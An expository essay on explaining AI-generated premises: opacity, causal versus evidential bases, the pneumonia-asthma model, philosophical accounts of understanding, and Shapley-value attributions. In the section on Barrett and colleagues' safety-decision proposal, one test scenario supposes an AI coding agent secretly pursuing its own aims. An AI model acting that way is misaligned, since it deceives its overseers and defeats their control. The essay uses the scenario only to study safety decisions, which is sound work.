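# Explaining AI-generated premises: what it would take for people to understand the basis of algorithmic recommendations

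## AI-generated premises and what their basis can mean

An AI-generated premise is a claim that an AI system produces and a person uses in reaching their own conclusion or decision. Loan officers, doctors, managers and mathematicians work with such claims, often without knowing how the system arrived at them. Computer scientists have built a field, explainable AI, to find out, and philosophers and lawyers have also taken up the question, but it has not always been clear what they are asking for. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, complains that the literature has not sufficiently explained when a system nobody can see into is a problem, or for whom.

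People who draw conclusions from an AI system's output differ in what they have to go on. A loan officer who concludes that the bank should not lend, because its scoring system gave the applicant 580 points, has only that number. A doctor who puts a wrist in plaster after a program marks a hairline fracture on the X-ray can look at the image. A manager who asks a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text) which of two suppliers to keep gets a recommendation with several paragraphs of argument. A mathematician who needs a lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem, gets one from an AI system with a complete proof, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a process called formal verification.

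The definition excludes outputs that nobody reasons from. When a bank's system refuses a credit card application without involving an employee, the refusal is not a premise until the applicant starts reasoning from it ("I must look like a bad risk"). The definition also covers outputs that do not look like claims, such as a ranked list of job candidates. A recruiter who reads only the top ten is relying on the claim that the eleventh is no better.

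### Where premises come from

People based decisions on premises supplied by others long before machines could supply them. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped found AI research, built a theory of organisations on this fact. *Administrative Behavior* (Simon, 1997) describes a decision as the end of an assembly process whose raw materials are facts and values, which Simon calls decision premises. A firm about to launch a product takes one premise from its marketing specialists (how many people will buy it), another from its lawyers (whose patents it might infringe), and more from its engineers and finance department. One member's outputs become another's inputs, and an organisation steers its members in large part by determining which premises reach them.

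Simon defines accepting authority as letting someone else's decision guide you without independently examining its merits. Authority in this sense doesn't depend on rank, so an executive who takes a secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without a second look has accepted the secretary's authority. Likewise, a loan officer who passes on a score without examining it has accepted the authority of the scoring system. Simon already listed assessing credit risks and medical diagnosis among the jobs computers could do. He also saw that people might not examine what they receive, because information had become plentiful and they had limited time to attend to it.

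When a machine supplies the premise, the most obvious change is that the recipient has no one to question. If asked why she expects 40,000 sales, the marketing specialist will talk about customers and competitors, which determine whether the forecast is true. Müller gives the example of a rejected credit card application. The applicant who asks "why?" wants reasons that justify the decision, and a causal account of the computation does not provide them. Müller wants the people who use the system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but does not expect the system itself to justify anything.

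Machine outputs can also make value judgments harder to spot. Simon warned that problems do not reach an administrator with their factual and value elements already separated. A recommendation to decline a loan, for example, combines a factual premise, the predicted chance of default, with somebody's view of how much risk the bank ought to bear. The advice about the two suppliers probably mixes facts about delivery times with a view about whether reliability matters more than price, and the manager may not notice where the facts end and the view begins.

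*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes a further change that language models bring to management. These systems save managers attention by sorting incoming cases, proposing options, condensing long documents and letting them test trade-offs. But once proposals arrive in a form that suits a busy manager, with a plausible justification attached, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement". In Simon's terms, the manager still feels like someone weighing advice because the proposal comes with reasons, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the recommendation.

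All this should be compared with a real office, where colleagues do not always give sound reasons on request. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises Simon for crediting organisations with too much rationality, and points to the British wartime adviser Frederick Lindemann, who interfered with Patrick Blackett's attempt to base anti-submarine warfare on science. People can supply bad premises and have motives they do not mention, but others have long practice in suspecting these failings.

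### Trained models and written rules

The missing reasons have a technical cause. A programmed rule is written by a person, such as "refuse if the applicant missed two payments in the past year". Somebody chose two missed payments rather than three, and in principle the reason can be found by asking that person or reading a committee's minutes.

Engineers do not write a trained model in this sense. They choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and run past cases with known outcomes through it. After each batch, an automatic procedure measures how far the outputs were from the known outcomes and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the errors stop shrinking. In a neural network, the most common form today, the numbers sit on connections between layers of simple units, and each number sets how much one unit's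 output counts towards the next unit's input. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the typical count in the millions and the largest in the trillions.

If an inspector opens such a network and finds a weight of 0.037, the only explanation for that value is that, together with all the others, it made the errors smaller. The weight does not stand for income or for bone density. Buijsman and Durán stress that a neural network trained on climate data has no explicit representation of any physical quantity, unlike older scientific models, where an equation for the climate has a term for temperature. So it is very hard to tell which patterns in the data a given prediction depends on.

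Size is only part of the problem, since some trained models are small enough to read. Logistic regression, an old statistical method, gives each input a single weight, so anyone can see which inputs push the result up and which push it down. But a weight shows only that an input and the result went together in the training data, not why they did. This matters a good deal in the pneumonia case below.

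### Opacity

A person's lack of insight into such a process is usually called opacity. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if, given the kind of being they are, they could not possibly know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque in practice because they run through too many steps, too quickly, for any person or team to retrace.

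On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. The same model can be opaque to a patient and less so to the engineer who built it, or opaque today and less so next year. The definition also depends on which elements count as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as an essential part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to write down. Müller prefers a variant by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to, and cannot survey, the steps of the *justification*. The difference matters for the machine-proved lemma. The lemma is opaque if the relevant elements include the search through which the system found the proof. But if they are only the steps that justify the lemma, the proof contains them all, and a reader with enough patience can go through them, provided the proof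 is not too long.

Opacity also has different sources, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016. The first is secrecy, when a company or public body knows how its system works but does not disclose it. Müller calls this shallow opacity, since the bank could find out its reasons and tell the applicant if it chose to. The second is lack of technical skill, when the code or formula is open to inspection but the person affected cannot read it. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which prevent even experts from understanding a system. Disclosure removes secrecy and education helps with lack of skill, but neither does much to make a model with a billion weights understandable.

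In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. Someone competent to understand a network may still be unable to work through all of it, and if its makers retrain it every few weeks, the version under review may be obsolete before the review is done. Small models may avoid both kinds of opacity, but Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system trained on a large dataset has both. Their claim that these systems are opaque in principle is more contestable than their claim about practice, because it depends on what counts as understanding and on how good the tools for inspecting networks become.

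### Three things a person may be asking for

Someone who asks for the basis of an AI-generated premise may want to know its causal basis, which is what in the input and the computation made the system produce this output. They may want its evidential basis, which is the set of facts about the world that support the truth of the output. Or they may only want the system's track record, which is how often it has been right on similar cases.

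| Premise | Causal basis | Evidential basis | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit score of 580 | The inputs and weights that add up to 580 | Income, debts and habits that bear on repayment | The share of past applicants near 580 who defaulted |
| A fracture marked on an X-ray | The pixels and the computation behind the mark | The break, visible in the image or on a second scan | How often earlier marks turned out to be fractures |
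| Advice to keep supplier A | The manager's request and the computation that turned it into this text | Prices, delivery records, contract terms | How earlier advice of this kind worked out, if anyone kept count |
| A proved lemma | The search that produced the proof | The proof | How many of the system's earlier proofs survived checking |

A person can have any one of these and lack the others. A doctor who looks where the program points and sees the break has the evidential basis without needing to know anything about the network. A credit applicant may learn that five recent loan applications lowered his score by 40 points. He then has part of the causal basis, but he still doesn't know whether people who apply often are in trouble or just shopping around. If the bank has never tested its formula, he could know every weight in it and still have no track record to judge it by.

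The clearest case of a track record by itself is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of almost all proteins accurately. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute this success to an essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains, which means that new cases resemble old ones. The system has learned the results of folding but not the energies that drive it. It can correctly predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain that would never exist in nature without its heme, the iron-bearing part of the molecule. People can use such predictions well without an account of their causal basis, but they need to know when new cases stop resembling old ones. A neural network that replaced part of a climate model did well on its tests but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. The weak point of any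 track record is that it applies only to similar cases, and deciding whether a new case is similar usually takes some knowledge of the other two kinds of basis.

Buijsman and Durán report a similar distinction from Srećković and colleagues, between explaining the process that led to a prediction and explaining the phenomenon predicted. The first matches the causal basis. The second asks for more than the evidential basis does. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain and explains nothing about why it rains, and a person deciding whether to take an umbrella can stop at the barometer. (What more it would take to *understand* the rain is a question for accounts of understanding.)

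### The pneumonia model

The case that researchers in this field retell most often began in the United States in the mid-1990s, when a large project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues told the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and used one of the project's datasets again. It covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and describes each patient by 46 features such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings.

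The project chose logistic regression even though neural networks were the most accurate method. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, and on the dataset Caruana and colleagues reused, the networks led by about 0.02.

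The reason was a rule from another part of the project. One of the methods under comparison produced readable if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. That is absurd to a doctor, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

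The trouble lies in the step from the pattern to the decision. What the data contain is

P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually received),

and what a hospital needs in order to decide whether to send someone home is

P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

In an invented example, 5 in 100 asthma patients die after intensive care, and 25 in 100 would die at home. The hospital's records contain only the first rate, so a model trained on them puts asthma patients below the average risk of 11 in 100. A hospital that trusted the model would send home the people whom intensive care had been saving. The claim "asthma patients die less often" was correct about the past but is a bad premise for deciding whom to send home.

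The model's track record could not have exposed this flaw. The researchers tested their models on patients held back from training, but the asthma patients in that group had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a low predicted risk for them counted as correct. Fixing the flaw would, if anything, slightly lower the model's score on those records. Caruana (2017) later made the general point in a talk, asking whether an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, was safe to use on real patients. He answered on his slide that it was not safe until a human expert could understand and edit it.

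The project inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, since they had learned from the same data and were better at picking up patterns. This is a good inference, but nobody confirmed it by looking inside the networks. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining without the asthma patients or dropping the feature. They ruled the networks out because they worried about similar errors that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative weight and change it.

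Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same records. It draws a separate graph of risk for each feature and for a few pairs of features, then adds up the values for each patient. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a strong method whose models are hard to read. The readable model therefore lost no accuracy on these data. Its asthma graph again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk, but an expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

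Because the model was readable, people could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which is part of the causal basis. But recognizing this as an error required knowing how hospitals treated asthma patients, and the model did not contain that information. A programmer who knew nothing about pneumonia wards could have read the same rule and taken it for a discovery. Even for the doctors, the error was easier to notice because the rule was shocking. An error that agreed with what they already believed would have been much easier to miss.

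The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. The researchers on the original project had noticed neither problem, although they had readable models. Caruana and colleagues again suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains the lower risks, but they say this needs investigating before anyone edits the graphs. Another graph shows lower risk for patients with no recorded value on a common blood test, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. The graph for age has a small jump at 67 and another at 86. Retirement and a change of insurance might account for the first. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or whether it is an accident of the sample. Training the model on a second sample of patients would help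 to show whether the jump at 86 is real, but not whether doctors were causing it.

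## What understanding is and how it differs from having an explanation

A programmer on the pneumonia project could have repeated the asthma rule word for word and worked out how it lowered a patient's score, yet still recommended sending the wrong people home. Most philosophers would say that this programmer had an explanation of the low score without really understanding why asthma patients scored low. They disagree about what was missing. If a hospital wants its staff to understand a model's output, the answer affects whether it should give them more facts or have them practise on cases.

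### Knowing why and understanding why

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that a person can know why something is so without understanding why. His example is a man who knows only one thing about global warming, which he learned from serious television programmes: greenhouse gases cause most of it. The man has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, mentions a child who has learned from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how wiring could do that.

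Not everyone accepts that understanding why something happened takes more than knowing why. Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, holds that a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows why it happened. Part of the evidence is that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a drug works but doesn't know why it works. This still sounds contradictory after an "if", whereas "It's raining but I don't know that it's raining" is merely odd to assert and becomes acceptable after an "if".

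Alison Hills, who thinks of understanding as a set of abilities, uses a case of luck to argue that someone can understand why something is true without knowing why. A school hands out history books that are all badly wrong except one, and by chance a pupil gets the accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. According to Hills, the pupil was too lucky to know why Stalin was evil, but she understands why, since she can draw the conclusion from the reasons and do the same in similar cases. Sliwa replies that we routinely credit people with knowledge despite this sort of luck. A detective who spots the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it still knows who committed the murder. This seems right, and it makes Hills's example look weak.

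The opposite case, knowledge without understanding, matters more for people who use AI. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* discusses an example from Sliwa's later work. Smith, a doctor, and Jones, who has no medical training, both hear that their friend died of lung cancer, "small cell carcinoma". Although they heard the same true sentence, Smith understands better why their friend died. Sliwa argues that Smith knows more, because he can rule out possibilities that Jones lacks the concepts to consider. On Sliwa's view, understanding why something happened requires *enough* knowledge of why it happened, and the context determines how much is enough.

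Palmira objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know enough about that context, and how much is enough depends on a further context, which the person must also know enough about. But the regress starts only if people need knowledge about their context to respond to it properly. Palmira thinks that without such knowledge they could do so only by sheer luck, but they could also do so through training. A doctor learns on the wards which possibilities to ignore, without having a theory of her situation.

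On Hills's rival account, in *Understanding Why* (2016), understanding why something is so requires certain abilities rather than knowledge of more facts. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same when the reasons and the conclusion are somewhat different. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that understanding involves such abilities but holds that they are the same cognitive abilities that ordinary knowledge of facts involves, not a kind of practical know-how.

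If Sullivan is right, the two camps are closer than they appear. Both agree that Jones needs more than the sentence she was told, but Sliwa's view suggests telling her more about lung cancer, while Hills's suggests giving her cases to work through.

### One output or the whole model

Besides understanding why one thing is so, people speak of understanding a whole system, such as the stock market or the New York subway. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, and it means grasping how the parts of the system depend on one another. A loan officer wants to understand why an applicant scored 580, while the bank's head of risk wants to understand the scoring system.

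Páez argues that understanding why a model gave a particular result is a small part of understanding the model itself. Someone who knows about greenhouse gases but nothing about the atmosphere cannot answer what-if questions about the climate. Similarly, a loan officer cannot say how a score of 580 would have changed with different inputs without some grasp of the model that produced it. Páez therefore gives little credit to tools that let people change an input and see how the output changes. He thinks their users generalise on a very weak basis, and that genuine what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.

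This fits badly with another passage in the same paper, where Páez describes adjusting a lever or an input and watching the effects as a way to begin understanding a system. It would be better to say that people can learn from such experiments, but only what the results support. An officer who tries ten made-up applicants and finds that each extra credit application lowers the score by 8 points has learned something about the model, but not whether the sixth application also lowers it by 8 points or whether the pattern holds for students.

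A person may also want to understand what a model's output describes. Boge holds in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that scientists ultimately want to understand phenomena, and that explaining a model is at most a step toward that. Understanding the model does not guarantee understanding what its output describes. For example, an engineer who built a program for marking fractures may be unable to read an X-ray.

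### Whether it all has to be true

A homeowner believes that vandals burned his house down, but the fire was actually caused by faulty wiring. Even if his explanation is coherent, he does not understand why his house burned down. Duncan Pritchard, who gives this example, concludes that understanding why something happened requires a true account of its cause.

Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be strange to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, who has done most to defend such cases, calls these useful inaccuracies "felicitous falsehoods". Páez also gives the example of a subway map. It gets the distances between stations wrong and misplaces the tunnels, and passengers understand the network better as a result, but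 it must still show the right lines, stations and connections.

Elgin calls a good simplification "true enough". A model may be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter, or because it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on what someone wants to use it for.

Michael Strevens has a stricter view, on which understanding means grasping a *correct* explanation. He therefore has to account for scientists' frequent use of idealised models to explain things. For example, the textbook explanation of why a gas's pressure rises when it is compressed at constant temperature assumes that its molecules never collide with each other, although they do. In *Depth* (2008), Strevens interprets this false assumption as conveying the truth that the collisions make no difference to the relation between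 pressure and volume. Elgin and Strevens would accept many of the same simplifications, but Strevens's account gives a sharper test because it allows a simplification to leave out only what made no difference to the result.

Will Fleisher has defended simplified explanations of AI models along similar lines. Suppose a bank tells its loan officers that a credit score depends on income, debts and recent applications. This account is true enough for a nurse, because it closely matches how the model scores people with salaries. It matches badly for the self-employed, so for someone who runs a market stall it is no better than the story about the vandals. A loan officer can use it safely only if she knows which applicants it fits.

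### Five checks for someone who acts on a premise

Accounts based on ability have a practical advantage because other people can observe whether someone has the ability. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adopts this approach from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, who thinks we evaluate someone's understanding by looking at their performance, not by guessing what is in their head. We can derive five checks from these accounts. Suppose the scoring system gives an applicant a score of 580, with the true explanation that five recent credit applications lowered it by 40 points. A loan officer who understands this should be able to do the following.

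1. Predict the output on a new case. She should be able to say roughly how the system would score someone with the same income and debts who had applied for credit only once. Researchers call this test forward simulation.
2. Say what would have changed the output. If the applicant asks whether he would have scored 620 without the other applications, or whether waiting six months would help, she should have an answer. These are the questions that defeated the man who knew only about greenhouse gases.
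3. Recognise where the explanation stops holding. The model may have learned its penalty from people who made five separate applications over several months. If a comparison website now sends off five applications in an afternoon, she should suspect that the penalty no longer means the same thing.
4. Restate the reasons and draw inferences from them. This comes from Hills's list. The officer should be able to put the explanation in her own words, and to infer that two customers with identical debts can be 40 points apart.
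5. Judge whether the reasons support her conclusion. She is about to conclude that the bank should not lend. For this she needs to know whether people who apply often really do default more, and how much risk the bank accepts.

A person can do well on the early checks and fail the last one. The programmer who read the asthma rule could have predicted every asthma patient's score, and said how it would change if the patient did not have asthma, without knowing whether to send any of them home.

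The checks provide evidence of understanding, but they can mislead. Someone might pass the first by memorising a table of scores. Conversely, Páez points out that a person who has watched an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards without being able to put it into words. That person would fail the fourth check but might easily pass the first two. Using several checks together is safer.

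The standard for understanding also depends on the context. Wei, who has built a formal logic in which understanding comes in levels, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. In a classroom, the child may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but the same answer would not be enough in a university astrophysics seminar. Likewise, a loan officer may understand a score well enough to approve a small overdraft but not well enough to refuse a mortgage. Wei's logic compares two people's understanding only with respect to a particular claim, so it cannot express that one of them simply "understands better".

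### From a true explanation to understanding

Many demands for explainable AI assume that if people receive a true explanation they will understand. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The explanation is true, meaning that it correctly states why the system gave this output.
2. The person receives it, meaning that they read it, believe it and remember it.
3. Anyone who receives a true explanation of an output knows why the system gave that output.
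4. Anyone who knows why the system gave an output understands why it did.
5. Therefore, the person understands why the system gave this output.

Suppose a hospital correctly tells a clinician that its model predicts a low risk of death for asthma patients because such patients used to go straight to intensive care. He believes this and can repeat it a week later. Then the model predicts a low risk for a pneumonia patient with a history of chest pain. It doesn't occur to him that early, aggressive treatment might explain this prediction too, and he sends the patient home.

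The explanation was true and the clinician received it, so the first two premises hold. On Hills's account, the step from knowing to understanding fails because he cannot apply the explanation to a similar case. Sliwa could say that he knows a little about why the model favours asthma patients but that understanding takes more, which would make the fourth premise false as it stands. Someone might also insist that he is only repeating words and knows nothing, which would make the third premise false. The argument fails on all three views, though they differ about where.

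A defender could repair the argument by strengthening the second premise, so that receiving an explanation means taking it in well enough to use it. The argument then works, but only because taking an explanation in that well is already understanding it. An organisation that relied on the repaired argument would still have to find out whether its clinicians had taken the explanation in, because sending them the text does not show that they have.

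Suppose a person asks why a network classified an image as it did, and she is given every weight in the network and the value of every pixel. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Reading one per second without sleep would take her more than four months, so in practice she never receives the explanation, and the second premise fails.

Suppose, however, that she has a perfect memory and unlimited patience. She can now work out the network's exact output for any new image by doing the arithmetic. She can also find out what would have changed the output by altering pixels and recalculating. She therefore passes the first two checks perfectly. But she cannot say where the network stops being reliable, because the same arithmetic produces a classification for a photograph of a cat as readily as for an X-ray. The only reasons she can restate are 11 million numbers,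 and she has nothing to help her judge whether the classification supports a diagnosis.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt says that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. The woman with the perfect memory does not meet this criterion, because she can only calculate. A test of prediction therefore needs a time limit, or some other way to distinguish a person who sees what the model will do from one who runs it by hand.

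### Explainable or understandable

Some philosophers regard that list of weights as an adequate explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that making a thing more complex never makes it less explainable. It begins with Carl Hempel's account, on which a scientist explains an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near. A fuller explanation would add the friction of the surface, the distance to the magnet and detailed laws of force. It would be much harder to understand, but one could still deduce the ball's movement from the premises.

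Erasmus and colleagues then apply this account of explanation to a program from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The program uses a neural network, ResNet-18, and agreed with experts 90% of the time in clinical use. To explain one classification, Erasmus and colleagues would list all the network's weights and connections and the numbers that make up the image, add the rule that the program chooses the most probable category, and deduce the result. They think three other standard accounts of explanation fit such networks equally well.

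On this view, complexity impairs understanding. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but also depends on the person, so the same explanation may satisfy an engineer and baffle a radiologist. The radiologist then needs interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Páez had already proposed in 2019 that the field should aim at understanding. One reason was that traditional theories require explanations to be true, and he doubted that anyone could give a true and complete account of why a deep network produced a particular output. Another was that people differ, and nobody expects a parole officer to become a computer scientist. Páez complained that researchers were building explanations for themselves. He also noted that trust depends on what someone stands to lose as well as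 on what they know. In the later paper he recommends the label "understandable AI" and attacks the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues as "either trivial or false". He considers it trivial if it means only that *something* in the machine produced the output, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of what that was.

His arguments for the second half vary in strength. One is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many different settings would perform equally well. But this shows only that the training data do not single out one set of weights. An engineer who has the trained network on her computer can read off its weights. Outsiders cannot verify the weights when a company keeps its model secret, but the obstacle then is secrecy.

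Páez also argues that a list of weights contains no laws, because Hempel required laws to be general and the list describes one particular object. This has some force, since a model that a bank fitted to its own customers is very unlike the law of gravity. But he writes that a model's infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs make it "akin to a law of nature", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is nothing general in it. His best point is that even someone who can see all the weights can't connect them to the features of the input in a way that makes sense. Erasmus and colleagues could fully accept this and call it a failure of understanding rather than of explanation.

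Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology. Neither side thinks a radiologist would learn anything useful from 11 million numbers, but they disagree about whether understanding always requires an explanation. The orrery supports Páez's view that it does not, unless an unspoken grasp of how the planets move is itself a kind of explanation.

Whether the goal is called explanation or understanding also affects what developers have to do. By publishing its system's weights, a company could claim to have made the system explainable, but not to have made it understandable to doctors. Aiming at understanding is risky because a simple, false story may satisfy people more than a complicated, true one. Páez tries to guard against this by requiring a simplified model to fit the original, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users. He observed in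 2019 that none of the methods in a large survey of the field came with real experiments on how long people needed to understand the results.

### Feeling that one understands

Hempel kept understanding out of his theory of explanation because he thought of it as a feeling, and bad explanations can produce that feeling too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theorists as an example. De Regt responded by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and arguing that a person can have either without the other.

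In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far the feeling of understanding can mislead people. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with descriptions of what someone at different levels would know about how a crossbow works. Participants then rated their understanding of a long list of things, including everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. For a few of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the device works and rated their understanding again. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert description and gave further ratings.

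People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write the explanation, and were still well below the starting level after the test question. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The ratings rose again after participants read the expert description of the device, so the exercise had not simply made them less confident in themselves.

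General overconfidence does not explain the result either. When Rozenblit and Keil ran similar studies with other kinds of knowledge, ratings also dropped for natural phenomena such as tides, but much less for the names of capital cities, and hardly at all for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. People seem to be especially bad at judging whether they know how something *works*. One reason may be that they mistake what they can see for what they know. The overestimates were larger for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, and someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal that they could not have explained beforehand.

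These studies tested people's understanding of objects such as locks and toilets, and only experiments with users can show how far the illusion extends to AI. But by the last stage, the participants were in a similar position to someone who has just read an AI system's explanation. They had read a clear and correct text and felt that they now understood. They did not have to explain the lock again, so nobody knows how much of their renewed confidence was justified. A company that asks users whether an explanation helped them understand is collecting the same kind of rating.

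### Asking decision-makers to show their understanding

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that managers demonstrate their understanding of an advanced AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. These managers often rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to be a sign that somebody understood the system, because people had to understand it to write one. Now that AI can generate the document, a good safety case is no longer reliable evidence that anyone does.

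Barrett and colleagues use Elgin's account of understanding, in which a person who understands a subject can draw inferences about it, argue about it and perhaps act on it. They want the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement claiming that she understands enough to make this decision. She has to support that claim for the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and the choice to frame it that way. For each of these, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it and say how it might need revising. These abilities overlap a good deal with the five checks for the loan officer, although being able to revise the argument is more demanding than any of those checks.

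The proposal does not require anyone to understand everything. If the decision-maker cannot reconstruct part of the argument herself, she may rely on the people who produced it, as long as she understands what that part is for and states why she has good grounds to trust them. She also keeps a register of what she does not fully understand, recording how much of each item she understands and whether her decision depends on understanding it. For instance, she might not know how an evaluation works internally but need only its result. If her decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

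Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, but the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The other was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and even the decision. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has yet taken them, so there is no evidence about whether people who pass make better decisions.

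The tests matter more than the statement, because someone can make the statement without understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's participants would have signed a claim to understand a cylinder lock before they were asked to explain one, and a manager could have an AI system draft her whole statement. Two of the proposed tests address this problem. In one, the decision-maker defends the safety case without automated assistance, and in the other she responds to a plausible piece of AI-generated reasoning that contains a logical flaw.

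## Explaining a prediction by its inputs, and models simple enough to read

To tell an applicant what would have changed the applicant's score, a loan officer needs to know how the score depends on income, debts and job. When the model is too complex to read, software can change the inputs and record what happens to the output. The result is a post hoc explanation. Many of these are feature attributions, which give each input, or feature, a number for its share in the output, such as "income +30, job tenure +20". These lists are easy to read, but readers can also easily draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

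Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model that uses only two inputs: whether the applicant has a good income, and whether he has been in his job for a long time. It gives 40 points to someone with neither, 60 to someone with a good income alone, 50 to someone with long tenure alone, and 90 to someone with both. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 65. One applicant has both, so he scores 90 and gets his loan.

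### Dividing up a score

This applicant has 50 points more than someone with neither advantage. It isn't obvious how many of those points to credit to his income, because income adds 20 points for someone with short tenure and 40 for someone with long tenure. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem about how the members of a team should divide what they earn together. He proposed adding the members one at a time, noting how much each one raises the team's earnings, and averaging that amount over every possible order.

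| Order | Income adds | Tenure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Tenure first | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features count. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half, so the formula gives the averages in the table.

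Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into a widely used method called SHAP. They considered explanations that break an output into a starting value plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and the numbers must add up exactly to the output. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its number must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulates some of the definitions and formally proves the theorems.

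Dividing up a score in this way can give only one result, but the applicant may want something else. Suppose he is about to change jobs and asks whether he would still qualify with short tenure. The officer sees "tenure +20", subtracts 20 from his score of 90, and tells him he would score 70 and be approved. But the model would give him 60, and the bank would refuse him.

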